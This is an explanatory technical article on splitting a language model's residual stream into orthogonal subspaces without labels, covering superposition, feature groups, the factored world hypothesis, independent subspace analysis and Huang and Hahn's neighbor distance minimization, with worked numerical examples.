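# Splitting a language model's residual stream into orthogonal subspaces without labels

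## What it means to partition the residual stream

Partitioning the residual stream divides a language model's internal state into parts. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, revises that list layer by layer, and uses the final version to predict the next token. This list is the residual stream, and it holds many kinds of information at once, including the token's identity and position, what came before it, and what the text is about. A partition rotates the space of such lists and divides it into smaller spaces at right angles to each other, in the hope that each will hold one kind of information.

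Some methods find the rotation from recorded activations alone, without labels for what each subspace should contain. Huang and Hahn introduced the best developed of these for language models, neighbor distance minimization, in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks.

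### The residual stream and its coordinates

A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. Each later layer reads the vector at a token's position through a linear map (a matrix multiplication), computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and it does no computing itself. Attention layers move information between token positions, while the MLP layers between them work on each position separately.

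An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token in one text at one layer. It is a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is in the hundreds in small models and can reach the tens of thousands in large ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models Huang and Hahn studied, $d$ is 1,536.

A direction in this space is a vector $w$ of length one, and the dot product of $w$ with $h$ measures how much of $h$ lies along it. A subspace is the set of all sums of multiples of a few directions. For instance, two directions not on the same line span a plane through the origin. Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, and two subspaces are orthogonal when every vector in one is orthogonal to every vector in the other, so a layer can add any vector inside one subspace without changing what a later layer reads from an orthogonal one.

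Elhage and colleagues expected models to use separate subspaces of the residual stream. A single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to different subspaces and never interact. What a head writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. They also expected the stream to be crowded, because one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

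We have much less reason to treat the individual coordinates of $h$ as meaningful than we do subspaces, and orthogonal matrices help explain why. An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$. Its rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so multiplying $h$ by $R$ gives the coordinates of $h$ along a new set of perpendicular axes. This is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. It preserves all lengths, angles and distances between activations, and multiplying by $R^\top$ undoes it.

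Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through its own linear map, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting those maps to match leaves the model's function unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a 200-million-parameter model after replacing its normalization step with one that does not depend on the choice of axes. A random rotation changed the loss (the model's prediction error) by less than the usual variation between training runs.

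In the same paper, however, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of the ordinary model took on extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. The researchers tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. So the original axes carry traces of training, but the model does not need those particular axes, and anyone interpreting it can look for better ones.

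### Features, superposition and sets of alternatives

Researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three definitions without committing firmly to any, but it treated each feature as a direction. An activation is then a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, but vastly more that are nearly orthogonal. In superposition, a network represents more features than the space has dimensions by giving them non-orthogonal directions.

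Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly as its neighbors.

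Single neurons can respond to unrelated features because of superposition, or merely because the feature directions don't line up with the neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features that lie along perpendicular axes, one neuron each. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions stay orthogonal, and rotating them back gives each feature its own neuron again. A rotation can undo this kind of mixing, but it can't remove superposition because it leaves the angles between feature directions unchanged. At most, it can gather superposed features into the same block of coordinates, away from the other features.

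Partitioning the residual stream is worth doing if the features in a block belong together, which depends partly on which features occur at the same time. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, a decoder that takes the dot product with each direction and sets negative results to zero recovers it exactly, at any strength. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and the activation is the same as when no feature is active. Three features that never occur together can therefore share two dimensions and still be recovered exactly.

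Much of what a language model has to track comes in sets of features of which at most one is active at a time. For example, if the previous token is "the", it is no other token, and if the subject of the sentence is Alice, it is not Bob. Huang and Hahn, who give these examples, call such a set a feature group. A single direction can at best represent one member of the group, such as "the previous token is *the*". We usually want to find the whole variable, in this case the identity of the previous token, and that takes a subspace.

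*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and a single direction cannot represent position on a circle. But their notion of a unit is stricter than Huang and Hahn's. They count a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible only if no rotation and shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A set of mutually exclusive alternatives with a separate axis for each, such as their example of dog breeds, fails that test and splits into smaller features. Huang and Hahn want to keep such a set together, even though they describe their groups as closely related to Engels and colleagues' irreducible features. I read this as a disagreement about how finely to divide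 features rather than about how models work.

### The definition, with a small example

A partition consists of an orthogonal matrix $R$ and a dimension configuration, which is a list of block sizes $[d_1, \dots, d_S]$ that add up to $d$. To apply it, multiply the activation by $R$ and cut the result into consecutive blocks:

$$\hat h = Rh = \begin{pmatrix} \hat h^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ \hat h^{(S)} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat h^{(s)} \in \mathbb{R}^{d_s}, \qquad d_1 + \dots + d_S = d.$$

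Using consecutive blocks loses no generality, because reordering the rows of $R$ can place any set of new axes next to each other. Each dimension belongs to exactly one subspace, and the same $R$ and subspace sizes apply to every token of every text at a given layer.

Take $d = 4$, two blocks of two, and

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 0 \\ 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Rh = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \\ 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

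The part of $h$ in the first subspace has coordinates $(3, 4)$ and the part in the second has $(2, 1)$. The squared length is still 30 after the change of coordinates, with 25 in the first block and 5 in the second. We can write each part in the original coordinates by setting the other block to zero and multiplying by $R^\top$. This gives $(3.5, -0.5, 3.5, -0.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5, -1.5, -0.5)$, which are orthogonal and add up to $h$. Both parts involve all four original coordinates, so looking at those coordinates one at a time would not have revealed either part.

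Rotating the axes within a block changes the coordinates but not the subspace. For example, a rotation that mixes only the first two new coordinates might replace $(3, 4)$ with $(5, 0)$, but the two axes would still span the same plane. A partition therefore doesn't identify which directions inside a block are meaningful. Any orthogonal matrix, even a random one, satisfies the definition with any block sizes, so whether the blocks themselves are meaningful depends on how one picks $R$.

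### Choosing a rotation with and without labels

The older way to pick $R$ is to decide first what to look for. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, distributed alignment search. A person first writes a small program as a hypothesis about how the network solves a task. The method then searches for an orthogonal matrix that gives each of the program's variables its own subspace. To train the matrix, one runs the network on two inputs, replaces the part of an activation in one subspace with its value from the other input, and checks whether the output changes as the program predicts.

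Their smallest example is a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, coded as 0 and 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting hidden numbers, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the total is positive. One test runs the network on $(0, 1)$ but replaces the first hidden number with the one from a run on $(1, 1)$. If that number represented the first input, the answer would change to "true", but the total is about $-0.26$ and the answer stays "false". Undoing the rotation before the swap and redoing it afterwards gives $0.08$ and the correct answer, "true", because the network encodes each input along a direction rotated 20 degrees from the hidden axes.

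In a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal, the search found subspaces where every swap had the predicted effect. Swapping groups of unrotated neurons had the predicted effect at most 73% of the time. Users had to set the size of each subspace by hand until *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to learn the sizes too.

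The method's weakness is that it needs a hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace in BERT, an earlier language model, that behaved perfectly as a record of whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "mammal"). A further rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The entailment hypothesis fit the result of every swap, but it still wasn't the best description of what the subspace held. They also tried the search on untrained networks. It failed on small ones, as it should, but its score rose when the hidden layer was much wider than the input, because a large enough space contains random structure that the search can exploit.

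"Without labels" means that the method learns $R$ without the program, the paired inputs, or any marking of texts by topic, grammar or anything else. This also rules out training a linear probe, which fits a linear map from activations to a property that people have marked on the inputs. People still choose the texts, the layer and the algorithm's settings, and they may well use labeled examples afterwards to check the result.

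Sparse autoencoders, the more familiar tool, also need no labels. Methods such as principal component analysis return at most $d$ directions, too few if a layer holds more than $d$ features in superposition. A sparse autoencoder therefore learns an overcomplete dictionary, a set of many more than $d$ directions, and rebuilds each activation $h$ from a few of them. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, it computes coefficients $z = \sigma(Uh + b)$, where $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, and the reconstruction $\hat h = Dz + c$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions. Training adjusts $U$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to keep the reconstruction close to $h$ while few coefficients are active. The reconstruction only approximates $h$, whereas the blocks of a partition always add up to $h$ exactly.

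### Entropy and mutual information

Without labels, a method must distinguish good partitions from bad ones using only the activations. The natural criterion is independence, meaning that knowing what is in one subspace should reveal as little as possible about the others. Entropy and mutual information make this precise. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about a value before seeing it. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. Mutual information measures how much seeing one value reduces the uncertainty about another. It equals the sum of the two entropies minus the entropy of the pair, and it is zero exactly when the two values are independent.

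Suppose two features lie along perpendicular axes, and each is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each coordinate has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair has 2 bits, so their mutual information is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are, up to scale, the sum and difference of the two features. The sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The difference is $-1$, 0 or 1 with the same probabilities, so its entropy is also 1.5 bits. The pair still has 2 bits because the rotation is invertible, so the mutual information rises to $1.5 + 1.5 - 2 = 1$ bit. For example, if the sum is 2, the difference must be 0.

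The rotation changed the entropies of the parts but not the entropy of the whole. The same holds for real activations. Because they are continuous, stretching the space would change their entropy, but an orthogonal matrix does not stretch the space. Huang and Hahn use this fact to explain why their method should find independent subspaces.

An algorithm will return a partition whether or not a language model contains such subspaces, so the first step is to determine whether they exist. If there is reason to expect them, the next steps are to learn the rotation, set the number and size of the blocks, test by intervention whether the model's output depends on particular blocks, and work out what each block encodes. One can then make an informed choice between a partition and an overcomplete dictionary for a given task.

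## Judging whether orthogonal subspaces should exist

A partition into orthogonal subspaces is informative only if training leads the network to put different kinds of information in orthogonal subspaces. One argument that it should is based on which features occur together, and another on what a network must track to predict the next token. Results from small networks partly support both arguments. But information can also sit in distinct subspaces that aren't orthogonal, and no rotation can fully separate those.

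### Why feature groups should get separate subspaces

Huang and Hahn built their argument on the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Here $x$ lists the strengths of the features, each between 0 and 1. The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, $b$ holds an offset for each feature, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to bring $x'$ close to $x$.

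Features that never occur together can share dimensions without loss, as the example of three features in a plane showed. But suppose two features are both active at strength 1, their directions have length one and dot product $c$, and the offsets are zero. The network then computes $1 + c$ for each feature, so with $c = -0.5$ it recovers only half of their true strength. If two features often occur together, the network therefore recovers their strengths less accurately unless their directions are perpendicular.

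Elhage and colleagues found that superposition requires sparsity, meaning that each feature is usually absent. Huang and Hahn suggest that mutual exclusiveness may be the more fundamental condition. Sparsity makes every pair of features unlikely to coincide, whereas mutual exclusiveness can hold for some pairs and not others. Features should form separate groups only when the pattern is uneven in this way. In the ideal case, the groups are independent of each other, and each should have its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, with its features in superposition.

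To test this, they trained a toy network to store 40 features, in two groups of 20, in 12 dimensions. Each group had no active features 25% of the time and otherwise had one, chosen at random and active at a random strength. The trained network left 5.9% of the variance unexplained. Features in the same group overlapped, with 20 directions sharing five dimensions, but features in different groups were orthogonal. The same structure appeared with 160 features in 32 dimensions and with 400 features, in four unequal groups, in 64 dimensions. Neighbor distance minimization could largely recover such groups from activations alone, but the fact that the network stored them this way is more relevant to whether orthogonal subspaces should exist.

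The orthogonality depended on how often the groups were active together. When each group was silent 25% of the time, both were active in about 56% of examples. When Huang and Hahn made each group silent 75% of the time, that share fell to about 6%, and features in different groups began to overlap slightly. Groups that are rarely active together are themselves nearly mutually exclusive, so the network loses little if they share directions.

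Whether groups of features became orthogonal also depended on having enough dimensions. Another network had to store two groups of 5 features and two groups of 15. With 12 dimensions, it left 0.066 of the variance unexplained. With 10, that fraction rose to 0.166, and the network superposed the two groups of 15 on each other. Each feature in those groups was active in only 5% of examples, compared with 15% for features in the small groups, so errors on them added less to the loss. With 16 dimensions, the unexplained fraction fell to 0.016, and some features became orthogonal even within their own group.

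These conditions suggest where to expect orthogonal subspaces in a language model. Almost every token has an identity, a position and a predecessor, so those variables are active together nearly all the time. A variable such as the chess opening under discussion is inactive in almost every text. By Huang and Hahn's reasoning, keeping such a variable orthogonal to other rare variables has little benefit when the residual stream has to represent many variables.

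### When co-occurring features help each other

The toy groups were independent of each other, but words in real text are not. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real word statistics. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Writing $f_i$ for the presence of word $i$ and $w_i$ for its direction, the network reconstructs

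$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The sum is the interference from other words, which was noise in the toy networks above but can also be evidence. If "December" and "Christmas" have a positive dot product, the presence of "December" raises the reconstructed value for "Christmas", which is usually right because the words tend to appear together. A negative offset $b_i$ keeps weak evidence from producing false positives. For the word "Beatles", interference from the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it.

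This arrangement was strongest when dimensions were very scarce or when training penalized large weights, a common practice called weight decay. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay.

So co-occurrence alone doesn't make a network separate features. Interference between features from independent groups is pure noise, so those features should be orthogonal. If one feature makes another more likely, aligning them can save space. I think a network still has reason to separate independent variables, as Huang and Hahn argue, but a subspace may hold words from one topic as well as sets of alternatives. Looking for independent subspaces allows for both, since features that always exclude each other and features that tend to appear together are both statistically dependent. But Prieto and colleagues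 studied networks that reconstruct lists of words, whereas a language model has to predict text.

### The factored world hypothesis

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, arrived at orthogonal subspaces by asking what information a network needs to predict the next token. If several hidden processes together generate the text, the best possible predictor keeps a summary of what the tokens so far reveal about the current state of those processes.

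With two hidden switches, each on or off, the network could track the probability of all four combinations. This is a joint representation, and it takes three numbers because the four probabilities add up to 1. But if the switches are independent given the tokens so far, the network needs only two numbers, the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that the first and second switches are on. The probability that both are on is then $pq$, and the other three follow in the same way. A factored representation stores each process's summary, here $p$ or $q$, in its own orthogonal subspace.

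In general, for $N$ processes whose states need $d_1, \dots, d_N$ dimensions, the two representations require

$$\text{joint: } \prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n - 1, \qquad\qquad \text{factored: } \sum_{n=1}^{N} (d_n - 1).$$

For five processes with three dimensions each, the joint representation needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions and the factored one needs $5 \times 2 = 10$.

The factored representation loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the next token is known, the summary of each process can be updated without using the others. Formally, each token $x$ acts on the joint hidden state through a linear operator $T^{(x)}$, which must be a tensor product of one operator per process, $T^{(x)} = T^{(x)}_1 \otimes \dots \otimes T^{(x)}_N$. The processes may still influence each other. For example, one process's behavior may depend on what another has just emitted,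 as long as that can be identified from the token.

The factored world hypothesis is that transformers are biased toward the factored form, even when the joint form would predict better. To test it, Shai and colleagues generated data from five processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. Each of the 432 combinations became a single token, so the data didn't indicate which symbols a token stood for. They then trained a four-layer transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token.

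The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations fell from about 100 before training to 11 after it. The theory predicts 10 for the factored form and 135 for the joint form. A 120-dimensional stream is too small to hold the full joint representation, so the stronger evidence is that a 480-dimensional model, which was large enough, also learned the factored form.

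A low total does not by itself show that the processes occupy separate subspaces. To locate each process's subspace, Shai and colleagues varied only that process's symbols, held the others fixed, and recorded the directions in which the activations changed most. The dimensions needed for the five processes added up to 14, while all the recordings together needed 12. The researchers take this near match as a sign of approximate orthogonality, but it shows only that the subspaces have few directions in common. The dimensions of two lines 10 degrees apart would match exactly, since each line has one dimension and together they span two.

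Their other measure does test for right angles. It averages the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, giving 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. The researchers compared the two main directions of each process, which matches the two dimensions the theory assigns to each. The overlap dropped markedly during training for all ten pairs of processes.

The network still factored its activations when each process depended on the ones before it in a chain. This kind of dependence preserves conditional independence, so the researchers broke it by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer who suspects that a token is noise has to discount the evidence it gives about all five processes, so beliefs about them become correlated and the factored form loses information. Even so, at every noise level up to 50%, the networks' activations first shrank to about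 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They expanded later, and by more when there was more noise.

This is good evidence that small transformers tend to factor, at least early in training. It is at most suggestive for large language models, because the training data consisted of five separable processes and most of the sequences were eight tokens long. Shai and colleagues argue that frontier models face even stronger pressure to factor, because a joint representation of everything in their training data could never fit, but they did not test this. The noise experiments also give some reason for doubt, because continued training moved the noisier networks away from the purely factored form, and natural language surely violates conditional independence too.

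The experiment also supports orthogonal subspaces, but not feature groups. Each subspace held a continuously varying belief about the state of one process, rather than one feature from a set of alternatives.

### An argument from new combinations

Work on image models gives another reason to expect right angles. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied linear classifiers trained on a network's output vectors for some combinations of concepts. They required the classifier to work on all the other combinations, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on. For yes-or-no concepts, they proved that each vector must then be a sum of one part per concept, and that changing one concept must move the vector at right angles to the change produced by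 any other. Ten such concepts have 1,024 combinations, and the proof holds even when the classifier is trained on only 11 of them, a starting combination and ten others that each change one concept.

Uselis and colleagues found part of this structure in the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, where the parts for different concepts were nearly orthogonal. Models with more of this structure handled unseen combinations better. But they acknowledge that requiring identical probabilities is an idealization, and the proof applies only to linear classifiers. Later layers of a language model process the residual stream nonlinearly, so the proof shows why orthogonality could be useful to them but not that it is necessary.

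### Separable but oblique

Suppose a network stores two independent numbers, $a$ and $b$, along directions 60 degrees apart:

$$h = a\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + b\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.866\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}a + 0.5\,b\\0.866\,b\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second coordinate depends only on $b$, but the first mixes $a$ with $b$. Other rotations can change the mixture, but none gives $a$ and $b$ a coordinate each, because the two numbers are stored along directions that are not orthogonal. An orthogonal partition therefore can't separate them. A general linear map can, because $b = h_2 / 0.866$ and $a = h_1 - 0.577\,h_2$.

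*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) measures how much this matters. It compares three ways of splitting a network's internal state into three parts, one for each of two functions and one for the remainder. The strictest assigns whole neurons to each part, the next allows any rotation, and the most flexible allows any invertible linear map that keeps distortion of the space within a limit. Unlike neighbor distance minimization, the method is supervised, training the map so that each part carries the information for its own function.

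Their strongest test was on recurrent networks, which update one internal state step by step. The researchers deleted one part of the state while the network performed its tasks. In a double dissociation, deleting one part harms only the first task and deleting the other harms only the second. They scored this as

$$\max\big(\text{smaller drop on a targeted task} - \text{larger drop on a spared task},\; 0\big).$$

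In one experiment, networks classified either the motion or the color of a stimulus, with 87.2% accuracy on both tasks. Deleting the motion part lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on color. Deleting the color part lowered it to 55.8% on color and 84.6% on motion. The smaller drop on a targeted task is 31.4 points and the larger drop on a spared task is 3.6 points, so the score is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28.

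That score came from a general linear map. Other networks had learned 11 tasks, and the researchers tried to separate two that have no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and picking the stronger of two stimuli. They trained one version with the softplus activation function and another with tanh. Saha and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Network | Neurons | Rotation | General linear map |
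|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks, softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 11 tasks, tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion and color, tanh | near 0 | near 0 | 0.28 |

Individual neurons specialize in the softplus network but not in the tanh network trained on 11 tasks, where a rotation still reveals much of the separation. The motion and color networks should worry anyone learning a partition, because the two functions are separable but no rotation separated them at any subspace size the researchers tried. Small differences in the table mean little. Every rotation is also a linear map, so allowing any linear map can't lower the best possible score, and the drop from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from an imperfect search.

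Two results suggest that even a flexible map cannot separate everything. When the researchers shuffled the correct answers before training the map on the motion and color networks, the score fell to about 0.01. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, the best linear map scored only about 0.05.

### Syntax and meaning in language models

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces for syntax and meaning in Pythia 160M, Pythia 410M and GPT-2 XL. They trained the maps on sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same grammatical structure but different words. They then tested whether a new sentence's nearest neighbors were paraphrases in the meaning subspace and sentences with the same structure in the syntax subspace.

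The scores below compare the two subspaces, counting only the single nearest neighbor. A syntax score of 0.85, for instance, means the meaning subspace found the correct syntactic match only 15% as often as the syntax subspace did. A score of 0 means the two did equally well.

| Model | Property | Neurons | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
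| Pythia 160M | Meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 410M | Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL | Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Rotations did far better than neurons in every case. For syntax, they came close to general linear maps. For meaning, they matched general linear maps in Pythia 410M but fell well short of them in the other two models.

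Oblique angles may not explain all of that shortfall. Unlike a rotation, a general linear map can also stretch the directions inside a subspace, changing which sentences count as nearest neighbors. The deletion tests on recurrent networks don't have this problem, because stretching the coordinates inside a part doesn't change what deleting it removes.

These are real language models, so this is more direct evidence than the toy networks provide. It shows that perpendicular subspaces can hold largely different information about a sentence. The researchers did not delete either subspace and measure the effect on the models' predictions, so the result doesn't show that the models use the subspaces separately. That test matters because in their motion and color networks, linear regression found two nearly perpendicular directions that tracked motion and color well, but deleting either direction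 changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The test also used activations averaged over whole sentences, and it separated two properties that the researchers had chosen in advance. A full partition has to divide the entire space at every token, without properties chosen in advance. If the model stores some variables obliquely, the best rotation will leave their subspaces statistically dependent, and measuring mutual information can reveal this. Rescaling the activations before rotating them, known as whitening, can make some oblique subspaces perpendicular, but it has a drawback. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that they assume strong orthogonality, and they list this as one possible reason some of their smaller subspaces had no clear interpretation.

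## Choosing what the rotation should minimize

Once we fix the block sizes, every orthogonal matrix $R$ defines a partition, and we need a score computed from the activations alone to choose among them. The simplest score is variance. Independence between the subspaces is closer to what we want, but it is hard to measure in many dimensions, so neighbor distance minimization (NDM) minimizes a substitute, the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbor within each subspace.

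### Sorting by variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on until it has $d$ axes. Cutting this sorted list into blocks gives a partition.

Variance is weak evidence of which axes belong together. Suppose a variable A occupies two axes with variances 9 and 1, and an independent variable B occupies two others with variances 8 and 2. PCA orders the axes by variance (9, 8, 2, 1), so splitting them in that order into blocks of two puts one axis from A and one from B in each block. In real models, a few directions hold most of the variance. Huang and Hahn measured GPT-2 Small after layer 6 and found that the 32 directions of greatest variance, out of 768, hold about 78% of the total. They warn that PCA can pack all kinds of information into a few high-variance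 blocks.

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Guda proposed a variant whose first component is the direction that the model's output layer associates with the predicted token. PCA then sorts the remainder into three bins of decreasing variance. Scrambling the top bin changed the first generated token in 64% of prompts, while scrambling a random subspace left the text unchanged for about 23 tokens on average, so the ordering is somewhat related to the model's behavior. But Guda describes the bins as divisions of a continuum, and the last one contains about 99% of the dimensions. The first direction also changes with the predicted token, so the variant does not provide the single rotation for all tokens that a partition requires.

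### From independence to a sum of entropies

Independent subspace analysis (ISA) is a signal-processing problem that closely resembles ours. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz illustrate it with a party where separate groups discuss unrelated topics, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*. What people say depends on the others in their group but not on the other groups. The task is to recover the groups from several recordings, each a different mixture of all the voices. If every group has one member, ISA becomes the better-known independent component analysis (ICA).

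To score a candidate partition, ISA uses total correlation, which extends mutual information to more than two variables:

$$C = \sum_{s=1}^{S} H(\hat h^{(s)}) - H(\hat h).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $\hat h = Rh$ is the rotated activation, and $\hat h^{(s)}$ is its part in subspace $s$. Total correlation is zero exactly when these parts are mutually independent.

For a continuous variable, entropy is the average of $-\log f$, where $f$ is the probability density. A variable spread evenly over a region of volume $V$ has entropy $\log V$, so low entropy means that the values crowd into a small volume. Multiplying by an invertible matrix $W$ scales all volumes by $|\det W|$, and therefore

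$$H(Wh) = H(h) + \log |\det W|.$$

An orthogonal matrix has determinant 1 or $-1$, so the last term vanishes and $H(Rh) = H(h)$ for every rotation. The total correlation becomes

$$C(R) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} H(\hat h^{(s)}) - H(h),$$

and only the sum depends on $R$. Minimizing total correlation is therefore the same as minimizing

$$J(R) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} H(\hat h^{(s)}).$$

This is the ISA cost function. It is convenient because we only have to estimate the entropies of the smaller blocks, not the entropy of the whole space. Comparing partitions this way makes sense only if the block sizes stay fixed, because a single block containing everything would have a total correlation of zero.

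### Estimating entropy from neighbor distances

We have a sample of activations but not their density, and estimating a density in dozens of dimensions is impractical. Kozachenko and Leonenko's 1987 method avoids this by using the fact that points in dense regions have close neighbors. *Estimating Mutual Information*, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, gives the derivation.

Take $N$ points in a space of $D$ dimensions, and let $\epsilon_n$ be twice the distance from point $n$ to its nearest neighbor. The ball around the point that just reaches this neighbor has volume $c_D\,\epsilon_n^D$, where $c_D$ depends only on $D$. If the density is roughly constant inside the ball, the probability of landing in it is

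$$p_n \approx c_D\,\epsilon_n^D\, f(x_n).$$

The expected value of $\log p_n$ turns out to be $\psi(1) - \psi(N)$ whatever the distribution. Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large $N$. Taking logarithms, solving for $-\log f(x_n)$ and averaging over the points gives

$$\hat H = \psi(N) - \psi(1) + \log c_D + \frac{D}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \epsilon_n.$$

Only the last term depends on where the points are. The factor $D$ is there because volume grows as the $D$-th power of distance. For example, doubling every distance in a 32-dimensional space multiplies volumes by $2^{32}$, which should raise the entropy by 32 bits. The formula gives the same increase.

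The estimate becomes less reliable as the dimension grows. In *Analysis of k-Nearest Neighbor Distances with Application to Entropy Estimation*, Singh and Póczos (2016) proved a bound on its systematic error that shrinks at best as $N^{-2/D}$, where $D$ is the dimension of the set that the data occupy. With $D = 32$, halving this bound takes about 65,000 times as many points. Activations confined to a few lines or surfaces within a block have a much smaller $D$, so the bound can shrink much faster.

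### The loss, and an older version of it

NDM replaces the entropy of each subspace with the mean distance to the nearest neighbor:

$$L(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\; \min_{m \neq n} \left\lVert \hat h^{(s)}_n - \hat h^{(s)}_m \right\rVert.$$

The method searches for a neighbor separately in each subspace. For instance, two activations can be close in the subspace for the previous token but far apart in the one for the topic.

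Huang and Hahn motivate this loss with feature groups as well as with entropy. If a subspace holds one group, its activations lie along a few lines through the origin, one for each feature. A subspace that mixes two groups also contains sums of their features, which fill planes. Points on a line have much closer neighbors than points spread over a plane. For example, 1,000 random points on a line of length 1 are on average about 0.0005 from their nearest neighbor, compared with about 0.016 for 1,000 random points in a unit square.

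Huang and Hahn also tried to minimize dependence more directly. They first trained a neural network to estimate the mutual information between two subspaces while adjusting $R$ to reduce the estimate, but this did not lower the mutual information much. They also trained two networks to predict each subspace from the other while adjusting $R$ to make prediction harder. This worked better, but it was hard to train and left much more mutual information than a version of NDM did. They caution that the optimization may be to blame rather than the objectives. Both alternatives train $R$ adversarially against neural networks, whereas NDM only minimizes a distance.

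Finding independent subspaces from neighbor distances is an idea twenty years older than NDM. *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances* (Póczos and Lőrincz, 2005) solved the ISA problem by estimating the subspaces' entropies from these distances, and tested the method in simulations. Póczos and Lőrincz published a companion method the same year, in *Independent Subspace Analysis Using Geodesic Spanning Trees*. *ICA Using Spacings Estimates of Entropy* (Learned-Miller and Fisher, 2003) had already used related entropy estimates, based on the gaps between sorted values, to find single independent coordinates.

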